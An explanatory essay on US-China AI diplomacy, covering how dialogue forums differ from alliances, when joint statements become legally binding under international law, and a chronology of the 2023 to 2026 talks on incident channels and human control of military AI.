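# Dialogue forums between rival AI powers, and what makes agreements without an alliance binding

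## What dialogue forums are, and how they differ from alliances

A dialogue forum is a recurring meeting of governments that can issue statements or agree on rules but has no power to compel its members. Rival states rely on such forums because they share dangers that none can manage alone, yet will not promise to fight for one another or accept a common authority over their security. In artificial intelligence (AI), the forums now include talks between the United States and China, a series of international summits and several United Nations bodies. Most of what governments agree to there are political commitments, which are promises they do not intend to be binding under international law. Diplomats and scholars have long disagreed about whether such promises change what states do.

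Cooperation between rivals can look odd, as it did in November 2026. On 16 November the US Commerce Department filed a rule that tightens controls on advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That day President Trump held talks with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and on 20 November he told reporters in Washington that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain or when negotiators would draw them up. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, saw no conflict between the two policies. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions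 should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and says that competition for AI supremacy does not affect it. The announcement alone does not settle whether that week showed hypocrisy or the ordinary conduct of rivals who compete over capability and fear the same accident.

The United States and China matter most here because they are the frontier AI powers, the states whose developers build the world's most capable models or ones close to them. American models lead. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months. Even a nine-month gap is small enough that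 a rule on dangerous systems covering only one of the two countries would soon leave models of similar strength outside it.

### What counts as an alliance

Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, defines an ally narrowly as a state that another state has committed by treaty to defend, or fights alongside in a war. NATO is the standard example of an alliance. Under Article 5 of its 1949 treaty, members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all, though each member decides what action it considers necessary.

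Even promises of this kind are open to dispute. The defence clause between the United States and Japan does not say whether American forces may invoke it before Japan has determined that it is under attack and asked for help. Japan insists that they may not, according to the Lieber Institute at West Point. The Pacific treaties that Washington signed in the 1950s are looser still, though most people would call Australia, a party to one of them, an American ally. White & Case (2026), in a paper on security guarantees for Ukraine, interprets the treaty with Australia and New Zealand, and the one for Southeast Asia, as essentially requiring members to consult after an attack, and to act only if the attack endangers their own peace and safety.

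Political scientists who count alliances use a wider definition. The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions dataset (ATOP) codes the content of military agreements that states signed between 1815 and 2018. QoG, the data portal of the Quality of Government Institute in Gothenburg, republishes it and lists five kinds of promise:

- to defend a partner under attack;
- to support a partner militarily in other circumstances;
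- to stay neutral in a partner's conflict;
- to refrain from force against the partner;
- to consult.

An alliance requires a formal agreement, and QoG's *Member of an Alliance* adds that the agreement must concern military cooperation in the face of an actual or potential conflict. A promise to fight therefore meets this requirement, but other forms of military cooperation can too.

*Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2015) examines the alliances of 1815 to 2003 that require military coordination against an adversary, excluding agreements that promise only non-aggression. It finds that 32% are consultation pacts, which promise only to consult and to try to coordinate. Its example is the 1912 understanding between Britain and France. The text stated that neither government had committed itself to joint action, so either could stay out of the other's war without breaching the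 agreement. It also confirmed that the two military staffs would go on planning together. An adversary reading it had reason both to expect and to doubt that Britain would help France. Britain did enter the war on France's side in 1914, giving Germany's invasion of neutral Belgium as its reason.

NATO passes both tests, but the Quad, a grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, passes neither. It has no founding treaty, and its members give each other no security guarantee through it, although Japan and Australia each have a separate treaty with the United States. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, nevertheless places the Quad among "quasi alliances" and notes that India has described it as a "nonmilitary alliance". It uses a 1987 definition by the political scientist Stephen Walt, which counts any formal or informal arrangement for security cooperation between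 sovereign states as an alliance. That definition is too broad to separate rivals from friends, because read literally it would include a telephone line on which American and Chinese officials warn each other of AI accidents.

A US-China dialogue is clearly not an alliance under the narrow definition. It is not a consultation pact under ATOP either, although an agreement to talk during an emergency resembles one. Partners in a consultation pact confer on a joint response to somebody else, whereas Washington and Beijing would be conferring about the danger each poses to the other. Friendly language alone would not make them allies. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting refers to a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but QoG's *Non-Aggression Obligation* excludes statements of perpetual friendship or respect for sovereignty unless the parties also actively promise not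 to use force. If the two governments put such a promise in a formal agreement, the dataset could record them as allies while they kept arming against each other. The narrow definition is therefore more useful for judging AI diplomacy, and "alliance" without qualification here means a promise of military support.

Members of the Quad can leave much unwritten because they worry about the same third country and each has some reason to want the others strong. In a forum between rivals, such as the US and China, the members worry about each other, so each government has to judge whether a proposal would reduce a common danger or merely slow its own side down.

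### China's preference for partnership

Chinese officials sum up their policy as "partnership, not alliance". Such a partnership is a standing relationship in which two governments cooperate on chosen subjects, with no duty to defend each other and no named enemy. It avoids what scholars of alliances call entrapment, where a state fights a war it did not want because abandoning its ally would be too damaging. Chinese officials also use the phrase to criticize the United States, whose alliances in Asia they see as aimed at China. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that the United States and nine partners in Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains, had signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The Chinese foreign ministry responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposes closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US,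 nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

China's treaties do not fully match the slogan. Its 1961 treaty with North Korea promises military aid, which makes it an alliance by any definition. Its 2001 treaty with Russia has no such promise, but the two states agree not to use force against each other and to consult when either sees a threat of aggression, which is enough to count as an alliance under ATOP's definition. China avoids any duty to fight, except in its treaty with North Korea.

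This preference makes forums attractive to China, and the United States has also come to favour light commitments. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, explain that the executive branch claims it can make non-binding agreements on practically any topic without going to Congress, and that until a law of 2022 it had no duty to report them. Both governments therefore have domestic reasons to choose a political commitment over a treaty, even for promises they take seriously, so the choice is poor evidence that either means to break its promise.

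### How governments design a forum

Governments setting up a forum make several choices that affect what it can later achieve, and the first is membership. In a forum of two, bargaining is quick and each member knows at once if the other has failed to deliver, but all other countries remain free to do as they like. A larger membership applies a rule to more countries but also brings more objections to it. Leaving a rival out makes agreement easier, but the members then obtain nothing from that rival. For example, the Pax Silica partners can work together against the smuggling of AI technology, but they cannot promise restraint on China's behalf.

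A forum's mandate sets what its members may discuss. Before Shenzhen, Bessent described a narrow one that would give the two sides ways to warn each other of safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. Progress on a short list is easier to check, and a trade dispute need not stop it. A broad mandate lets members exchange concessions across subjects. For example, China might accept limits on its models in return for chips, which a forum confined to safety could never arrange. But members could then bring any dispute into the talks.

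Most forums between rivals work by consensus, so any participant can block an outcome by objecting. No other rule is possible between two governments. In larger bodies, consensus pulls the text towards what the most reluctant member will accept, and critics usually complain about the bland wording that results. Majority voting would work worse between rivals, because a great power that loses a vote can ignore the result if the forum has no power to compel it. Under consensus, a government that has accepted a text also cannot later claim that a majority imposed it.

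Some forums have a secretariat, a permanent staff that keeps the records, circulates notices and prepares the next meeting. Others depend on whichever senior officials are in charge. The US-China arrangement for AI incidents still depended on officials in mid-November. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but VOA, citing Reuters, reported that it was not yet operating and that communication relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Such contact can be fast, but it is a poor basis for an emergency mechanism because it is lost when the officials leave.

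Review meetings set a fixed date on which each member has to account for what it has done. Without them, a promise can lapse silently, since no member ever has to say that it has stopped keeping it. Members can also withhold the next meeting, which gives a state that values it a reason to keep the last agreement, though a weak one if the meeting is all it stands to lose.

Dialogues can produce separate national summaries, joint statements, signed but non-binding texts or, at the most formal end, treaties. The Shenzhen meeting stood near the bottom of that range. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese summary recorded a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, while Washington had yet to publish its own account. The American version reached the public through remarks to reporters and a television interview. When each side writes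 its own summary, the two can later disagree about what was promised. A joint text at least gives them the same wording. Such texts are common. Bradley and colleagues assembled more than 3,000 American joint statements, communiqués and formal non-binding agreements, and had to send freedom of information requests to over twenty agencies to find the unpublished ones.

### What people mean by "binding"

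Arguments about whether a forum's agreements are "binding" tend to confuse whether the agreement is law, whether the parties obey it, and whether it changed what they do. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

Under international law, a state that breaches a legally binding agreement is legally responsible for the breach, while a state that breaks a non-binding one is not. The practical difference between states is smaller than this suggests, because few treaties have a court or police force to enforce them either. Bradley and colleagues point out that international law itself often depends on coordination, reciprocity and reputation, which can also support non-binding political commitments.

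To judge compliance, we compare what a state did with the text of the agreement. To answer the third question, we compare what it did with what it would have done with no agreement at all. The difference is the agreement's constraining force. Suppose a government plans ten missile tests in a year, promises to hold no more than twelve, and holds ten. It has complied fully, but the agreement's constraining force is zero. Suppose another government also plans ten, promises to hold no more than four, and holds six. It has broken its promise, but the agreement has prevented four tests. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement may also have no constraining force. If neither military ever meant to let a machine launch a major operation, both can keep the promise for decades without changing their plans. The promise might still calm fears on the other side, which is worth something, but compliance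 alone would not show that it had constrained either military.

Scholars of alliances describe this difficulty as distinguishing constraint from screening. An agreement constrains if it leads a state to act against its present interest. It screens if it attracts only states that would have behaved that way regardless. Chiba and colleagues argue that democratic leaders, who can lose office for breaking their word, take care to promise only what they expect to deliver. They find that alliances among democracies are more likely to contain duties to consult in place of advance commitments to fight. The states most bound by a promise are therefore also the most careful about making one, which makes the two effects hard to separate in the data. This evidence concerns military pacts and the fear of voters, so it applies to Beijing only loosely, but the warning about how to read compliance records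 still applies well. The informative cases are those in which a state's interests changed after it signed.

### Coordination and collaboration problems

How binding an agreement needs to be depends on the problem it is meant to solve. In a coordination problem, each side wants to follow a common rule once the other does. Suppose two friends are talking on the phone when the line drops. If both call back at once, each hears an engaged tone, and if both wait, nobody calls. Any rule that settles who calls back will work, such as that whoever rang first rings again, and once they share it, neither gains by breaking it. A clear statement is often enough to solve a coordination problem, and in those cases a forum that can only issue statements is adequate.

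Suppose the owners of two competing shops on the same street would both like Sundays off. If both close, neither loses customers to the other. But each would do better still by opening while the other is shut, and each knows the other has the same incentive. This is a collaboration problem, in which both sides gain from mutual restraint but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. Announcing a rule that both shops close on Sundays does not remove the temptation to open. The owners also need a way to see whether the other shop is open, which is easy on a street, and a penalty for whoever opens.

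Some agreements between rival AI powers give neither side much reason to cheat. Agreeing which office receives a warning about a runaway system, and what the warning should say, is close to this kind, at least until a government has something embarrassing to report. Limits on training powerful models are much more tempting to break, because each side could gain an advantage by exceeding them while the other complies, and neither can easily see what the other is running in its data centres.

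People disagree about how strong the temptation is in that second case. Many fear that if the United States slowed down, China would keep its pace and take the lead. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese developers gain more than this assumes from following closely behind American ones, because they can train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already proved. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would also have nothing new to learn from for about six months, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead more, though the essay estimates that they probably would not erase it. On this view, Washington could adopt some restraints without an agreement. The argument relies on an estimate that China would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if it could not follow in this way, roughly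 double the present gap. If Chinese developers depend on American models less than that estimate implies, delay would give up more of the American lead, and the United States would have a stronger reason to want a matching promise from Beijing and a way to verify it.

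## When a joint statement becomes law

Washington and Beijing could exchange legally binding promises on AI without calling them a treaty. International law requires no particular format. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the governments meant to create legal obligations, which can be hard to prove. Governments have bound themselves through meeting minutes, memorandums and exchanges of letters, sometimes while one of them denied doing so. In 2025, however, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, found that a document titled "Convention" had no legal force.

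### The test in the 2026 draft conclusions

The newest statement of the test comes from the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly established in 1947 to develop and codify international law. In 2026 it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements. Governments need not follow the conclusions, but courts and foreign ministries often consult the Commission's work. The first three conclusions cover the project's purpose, national drafting procedures and definitions, and the last two set out the test.

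To decide whether a joint statement is legally binding, a lawyer starts with whether the participants shared an intention to bind themselves legally. If they did not, the statement is not binding. Fife (2026) explains in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* that the drafting committee he chaired replaced "any intention" with "an intention" to make clear that it meant a single, shared one. If the evidence showed that Washington regarded a text on AI incidents as law and Beijing regarded it as a political gesture, the text would not be a treaty.

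The lawyer then checks whether the text states its legal status. A statement that it is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to identify what the participants intended. If the text does not address its status, the lawyer has to infer their intention from other evidence, including the wording, the circumstances of the negotiation and what the participants did afterwards. The lawyer must assess this evidence "as a whole", so a signature or a solemn verb cannot decide the matter alone. Sometimes the lawyer will not be able to infer the intention, and Fife notes that the committee chose its wording to allow for that.

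Members disagreed about the word "normally". Mathias Forteau, the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, had first proposed that an express statement by all the parties should be "sufficient", whether they declared the agreement binding or non-binding. The Argentine member, Mario Oyarzábal, agreed. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the Second and Third Reports* (2026), he saw no reason to doubt governments that had stated their intention, and argued that a qualifying adverb would encourage lawyers to look for ways around the statement. Other members were concerned about badly drafted agreements, which might disclaim legal force in one clause and send disputes to a tribunal in another. They did not want the disclaimer alone to settle whether such an agreement was binding. The version the Commission adopted covers only statements that an agreement is *not* binding.

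Some members also wanted a clause disclaiming legal force to create a presumption, which anyone claiming the agreement was binding would have to rebut. Santalova, who assisted the Commission's Russian member, reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that opponents thought a presumption would conflict with the duty to weigh all the elements together. They also insisted that nobody should infer from a missing clause that the parties meant to be bound. The committee left the point to its commentary. Forteau (2025) reviewed the case law in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* and found that courts had not relied on any presumption, which favours the opponents. The choice may matter little in practice, because a government that clearly disclaims legal force in one sentence, and leaves out clauses that contradict it, runs little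 risk of being bound under either view.

Governments can also combine binding and non-binding provisions in one agreement. Santalova describes two codes of conduct on maritime security that are expressly non-binding except for one provision each, on mutual assistance in the Yaoundé Code and on consultation in the Jeddah Amendment. Forteau had written that a single binding provision makes the whole agreement a treaty, and has promised to address these exceptions in the commentary. This approach could suit AI agreements. The United States and China might agree on a long list of political commitments and make only one of them legally binding, such as a duty to consult after a serious incident.

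The largest gap in the draft is the missing list of indicators, the features lawyers should look for when a text does not state its status. Draft conclusion 4 refers to later conclusions that do not exist yet, which Forteau is due to propose in 2027. Oyarzábal told the Commission he was puzzled that the list was missing, given how much material governments had already supplied. He also objects to one likely indicator, the parties' later conduct. He thinks such conduct might create a new obligation alongside a non-binding text, but he is not persuaded that it can turn the text itself into a treaty. If it could, a government might use the non-binding form to avoid the legislative approval that treaties require.

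### How courts have classified disputed texts

Until the list appears, past rulings are the best guide. Two of them concern documents that look alike and had opposite results.

In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels and issued a joint communiqué stating their decision that the ICJ should resolve their dispute over the continental shelf, the seabed whose resources both countries claimed. Greece took the case to the Court alone the following year, arguing that the communiqué gave it the right to do so. Turkey did not appear, but it denied in writing that the communiqué was an agreement to that effect. Nobody had signed or initialled the communiqué, but the Court did not decide the case on that basis in its 1978 *Aegean Sea* judgment, because a communiqué can be a treaty. It looked instead at the communiqué's "actual terms" and the circumstances in which it was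 drawn up, including the diplomatic exchanges before the meeting. Turkey had been discussing a joint submission, and the two sides would first have had to negotiate its terms. The Court concluded that the prime ministers had not agreed to let either side bring the case alone, and it declined to hear it.

The second document was the minutes of a meeting in Doha in December 1990, signed by the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. The minutes gave Saudi Arabia until May 1991 to mediate a dispute between Bahrain and Qatar over islands and a sea boundary. After that, the parties could take the dispute to the ICJ, which Qatar did. Bahrain's foreign minister objected that he had meant to sign only a political understanding, and pointed out that under Bahrain's constitution his signature could not bring a treaty about territory into force. The Court ruled against Bahrain in 1994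 because the minutes listed commitments the ministers had accepted, rather than just recording a discussion. It found it unnecessary to ask what either minister had privately intended. Forteau thinks the Court meant to exclude only intentions that a government claims after the event. Even so, a minister who signs a list of commitments cannot rely on a reservation he did not express.

A document's title does little to keep it from being binding either. Kenya and Somalia signed a memorandum of understanding in 2009, in which each agreed not to object when the other asked a UN commission to consider its claim to the outer continental shelf. When Somalia later sued over their sea boundary, Kenya argued that the memorandum committed them to settle it by negotiation. Somalia replied that the memorandum was not binding, partly because its parliament had rejected it. In 2017 the ICJ held that the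 memorandum was a treaty. It contained a clause bringing it into force on signature, and Somalia did not object for almost five years after Kenya registered it with the UN. Kenya still lost its argument about negotiation, because the Court read the memorandum as leaving both states free to take the boundary dispute to court.

In 2025 the Court decided that the "Convention" Gabon relied on to claim disputed islands from Equatorial Guinea was not a treaty. Gabon dated the document to a meeting of the two countries' presidents in Bata in 1974, but could produce only photocopies, which it had first presented in 2003. In the intervening decades it had discussed the same questions with Equatorial Guinea without relying on the text. The Court considered the document's terms, its context and the parties' later conduct. According to Santalova, some members of the Commission warn against drawing much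 from the ruling, because the central question was whether the document was a treaty or a draft of one. The ruling does suggest that a government that believes it has a treaty can be expected to mention it in later talks on the same subject.

The case closest to AI diplomacy is the arbitration that the Philippines began against China in 2013. In 2002, China and the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had signed a declaration on conduct in the South China Sea, in which they undertook to resolve disputes through friendly consultations and negotiations. China refused to take part in the arbitration, but published a paper arguing that the declaration was a binding agreement to negotiate and therefore ruled arbitration out. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2015. It held that a binding agreement requires "a clear intention to establish rights and obligations", and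 found that the governments had meant the declaration as a political document, which is how Chinese officials had described it during the negotiations. The tribunal also considered several joint statements between China and the Philippines. Some used the word "agree", but the tribunal found the surrounding language "political and aspirational in nature". Most joint statements on AI would probably be treated the same way.

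A dispute between Rwanda and the United Kingdom shows how much evidence a tribunal may need to decide whether an exchange of notes is binding. Under a treaty on the transfer of asylum seekers, Britain owed Rwanda two payments of £50 million. A new British government abandoned the scheme in 2024 and sent a diplomatic note asking Rwanda to forgo the money, with an annex under which the payment terms would be "accordingly amended". Rwanda answered that the arrangements were acceptable. Three months later, Britain announced measures against Rwanda over its forces in Congo, and Rwanda wrote that it was rescinding its consent. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026), the tribunal could not conclude from the notes alone that they amounted to an agreement. It also examined the drafts, including one in which Rwanda had proposed ending the payments, and Rwanda's internal record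 of a call between ministers, which noted that an approved text would be "legally binding for both parties". A majority of the arbitrators held that the exchange was binding and that Rwanda could not withdraw from it on its own. Abdel Wahab (2026), the arbitrator Rwanda had appointed, disagreed in his *Dissenting and Separate Opinion*.

National courts have looked for similar features. In 2017 the High Court of South Africa found that a nuclear cooperation agreement with Russia was binding. According to Forteau, the court was persuaded by the agreement's financial consequences, its provisions for settling disputes, its clauses on entry into force and termination, and its precedence over later agreements made under it. The court also considered a joint press statement that the parties made the day after they concluded the agreement. In 2012 Greece's highest administrative court held that ratification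 had not turned a statement by euro-area states about support for Greece into a treaty, because the statement contained no mutual commitments and the parties did not seem to have regarded it as binding.

The understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen, on human involvement in major military operations, has hardly any of these features. The two governments published no common text, and nobody has reported a clause on its duration or on disputes. The draft conclusions don't cover the understanding either, because they apply only to written agreements. A spoken agreement can bind states, but there would be little evidence to show a court that this one does.

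### Promises made alone, and promises to keep talking

A state can also bind itself without any agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the ICJ to stop French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. The Court held that a state takes on a legal obligation when it publicly declares that it will act in a certain way and intends to be bound, even if nobody replies or offers anything in return. Since France was now bound to stop, the Court found that it had nothing left to decide and closed both cases in December 1974.

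In principle, a president who announced that his country would never build a certain AI system could bind it in the same way, but the Court has since been careful with the idea. In 1986 a chamber of the Court ruled that Mali's head of state had not made a binding promise when he told a news agency that his country would comply with a mediation commission's findings in its border dispute with Burkina Faso. The judges reasoned that the two states could have made an ordinary agreement if they had wanted one, an option France did not have because it was addressing the whole world. The United States and China meet often and can sign formal agreements, so a court would probably hesitate to find an obligation in what either leader tells reporters.

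Rivals who talk for years may also wonder whether the law now requires them to continue. Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, and for much of the following century the two governments exchanged notes and issued declarations about giving Bolivia access to the Pacific. Bolivia argued that these had created a legal duty to negotiate. The ICJ examined each text and in 2018 found no such duty. Both presidents had signed one of the texts, the Charaña Declaration of 1975, and the Court said it could have been a treaty if they had shown an intention to be bound. Bolivia also argued that the texts together created an obligation even if none did so alone. The Court rejected this too, but said the two countries remained free to continue their dialogue.

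Under this ruling, neither Washington nor Beijing acquires a legal duty to hold the next meeting of an AI forum merely by attending the last ten. That makes the forum easier to abandon, but governments would be more reluctant to start talking if every round made it harder to leave.

### Why governments choose the non-binding form

In submissions to the Commission, states described flexibility and informality as the core value of non-binding agreements. Flexibility matters more for a technology that changes within months, since officials can revise a list of dangerous AI capabilities at their next meeting, while a treaty amendment may need new domestic approval. A non-binding text is also easier to abandon, as the United States showed in 2018 when it left the Iran nuclear agreement.

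The UN Charter requires members to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them, but has no such rule for political commitments. The states that adopted the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 declared it ineligible for registration to signal that it was not a treaty. Non-binding agreements suit officials who have no authority to conclude treaties. For example, two government institutes that test AI models could agree on shared methods without asking their foreign ministries to negotiate for them.

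A treaty would not give the United States and China much more enforcement either. Neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so a judge could hear their dispute only if they had agreed to that in the treaty or elsewhere. The injured side could demand compensation and an end to the breach, and could suspend some of its own legal obligations in response. But many of the penalties that Washington and Beijing would use, such as cancelling a meeting or tightening export controls, are mostly available to them without a treaty. A treaty would make accusations of a breach clearer and, in some countries, give the agreement a place in domestic law. Those are real advantages, but they may not justify a year of negotiation and a vote in the US Senate.

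The same convenience makes non-binding agreements hard for legislatures to supervise. Bradley and colleagues built their database to find out how many the United States makes. They separated joint statements and communiqués from formal non-binding agreements, which often look like contracts and were harder to find. They found that no executive branch office had been monitoring or collecting non-binding agreements centrally, and that neither Congress nor the public received them systematically, although they included some of the most consequential American agreements of recent years. The database is good evidence of how widespread and poorly documented these promises are, but it was not designed to measure how often governments keep them.

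Congress responded with the 2022 law, whose reporting rules took effect in September 2023. Each month the State Department must send Congress the text of any non-binding instrument that could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or that the chair or senior minority member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee requests in writing. The department must also publish the texts, with some exceptions.

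The law does not cover instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. So a written agreement with China on reporting AI accidents would probably have to go to Congress if the State Department or the Treasury made it, but might not if the Pentagon made it under its own powers. If the understanding were only spoken, there would be no text to send to Congress.

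### Legal effects of a non-binding text

A text that creates no obligations can still affect how courts apply existing ones, for instance by influencing how they interpret a treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to consider the parties' later agreements and practice regarding a treaty's meaning, and members of the International Law Commission noted that these agreements need not be binding. The United States and China, for example, are both parties to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. If all the parties accepted a statement on how the duty to protect civilians applies to AI-controlled weapons, a court could use it to interpret that duty.

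How a forum adopts a text affects how much the text counts in interpreting a treaty. In a 2014 case on Japanese whaling in the Antarctic, the ICJ said that recommendations of the International Whaling Commission could help to interpret the whaling treaty if members had adopted them by consensus or unanimously. It gave less weight to resolutions passed without Japan's support. A bland text that both the United States and China have accepted may therefore carry more legal weight against either country than a stronger text that a majority adopted over that country's objection.

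A separate treaty can also give a voluntary standard legal force. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules require members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. In 2002, the European Union lost a case to Peru because it allowed only one species of fish to be sold as "sardines". An international food standard permitted the name for other species, including Peru's, if the label made the difference clear. The standard was voluntary, but WTO law did not allow the EU to ignore it. Voluntary standards for AI products could gain legal weight in the same way.

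Domestic courts may also have to judge whether a foreign government will keep a political promise. The British scheme with Rwanda began in 2022 as a memorandum that both governments had declared non-binding. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled the policy unlawful because it found a real risk that Rwanda would send refugees back to countries where they were in danger, despite its assurances in the memorandum. The judges examined Rwanda's asylum system and its past conduct, including how it had carried out an earlier arrangement with Israel, and did not have to decide whether the memorandum was a treaty. Three weeks later the two governments signed the treaty that led to the arbitration.

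Lawyers disagree about how far these indirect effects go. Santalova reports that members of the Commission broadly recognised that non-binding texts can help interpret treaties, contribute to customary international law and lead to a later treaty. They were more cautious about estoppel, the rule that can stop a state from going back on a position when another state has relied on it to its detriment. If estoppel applied widely, a government that changed its testing rules because a rival had promised to do the same might have a legal claim if the rival backed out. That would protect governments that act first, but would also make officials more guarded about what they put in a joint statement. Forteau plans to propose draft conclusions on these effects in his next report.

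## The US-China government talks on AI, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese presidents have discussed AI at five summits since November 2023. Before the latest summit, in Shenzhen, officials from the two countries held two rounds of talks specifically on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in the United States in September 2026. The meetings have produced matching statements on human control of nuclear weapons, a plan for an incident channel (an agreed line for warning or questioning the other side about a dangerous event) and a spoken understanding on military AI. None of these is likely to be legally binding. The channel could still be useful, but the two governments have not said publicly what would trigger a call or who would make it.

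### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. Both governments said in separate accounts of the meeting that officials would hold talks on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States sent technology specialists to discuss what advanced systems might do. The senior director for technology at the National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technologies led them. China's delegation included members from the science ministry and the internet regulator, but its leader was the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, who was responsible for China's relations with the United States as a whole.

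The Chinese side dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical, four attendees told the Los Angeles Times. The Chinese delegates soon turned to export controls, which Washington had said beforehand it would not negotiate. The round ended without a joint text. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

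American officials disagree about why Beijing showed so little interest. Sullivan thinks that Chinese companies were focused on using AI in industry, so the extreme risks of the most advanced systems seemed abstract to their government. If so, Chinese officials might change their minds once they saw a dangerous system. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China was indifferent to the most advanced systems or ignorant of their risks. He thinks it has fallen behind because it lacks computing power. That would have given Chinese officials a reason to play down the danger, because a limit on capabilities hurts the country trying to catch up more than it hurts the leader.

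Biden and Xi reached one agreement before Biden left office. In Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The two governments published matching wording in separate accounts. That wording is narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. Command and control includes the sensors and communications used to warn a president of incoming missiles. If a president ordered a launch a few minutes after an AI system wrongly reported an attack, the order would not break the Lima statement, because a human would still have made the decision.

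The statement probably did little to constrain the United States, which had already promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human involved in such decisions. American officials had been urging China to make a similar promise, so Beijing's public commitment was a gain for them. It is harder to tell whether the statement changed any Chinese plans, since there is no public evidence that China meant to let a machine decide. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

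### The lapse and the return to talks

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found it uninterested and far more inclined to leave AI alone. No second round had taken place in the eight months between Geneva and Biden's departure, so the change of government was not the only cause of the lapse. The forum had no secretariat and no fixed date for its next meeting, so it could end without an announcement when the officials who had started it left.

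In spring 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. The Los Angeles Times reports that alarm in Washington and Beijing led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May. A senior American official said the White House wanted to use the visit to "open up a conversation" and had not decided how formal the channel should be. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told the newspaper that almost no American policymakers supported formal discussions with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race.

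The two presidents did not settle the matter at the Beijing summit and agreed to set up the channel only in September, after their trade negotiators had prepared for it. On the weekend of 19 and 20 September, Bessent and He Lifeng led an eighth round of economic and trade consultations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the two sides also held their first AI dialogue under that mechanism. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive", a phrase Chinese officials use for many meetings.

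Trump did not seem to want much more. Before Xi arrived in Washington, Trump wrote on social media that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added that China felt the same, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The summit ended on 25 September with an agreement to hold a regular AI dialogue and create an incident channel. The two sides also agreed to speed up their work on military crisis communications, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

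In 2024, diplomats and security officials met only once to discuss AI. Now that AI is part of the trade talks, Bessent and He have frequent occasions to discuss it, because they lead a negotiation that had already reached its eighth round. Both also have the confidence of their presidents. But a breakdown over tariffs could end the AI talks too. The arrangement has also confused responsibilities in Beijing. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*.

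### Shenzhen, the November round and Miami

Bessent set out what he wanted from the dialogue in a New York speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as hoping to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to share test methods and compare ways of keeping humans in command of advanced models. He also said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

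That meeting, on 19 November, lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time to discuss methods of testing models. The promised working round was a separate event. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gave its date as 27 November and said that officials were preparing it within the trade mechanism. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November essay on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the round as scheduled for that month. Both were published before the 27th, so they are evidence that the round was planned but not that it took place.

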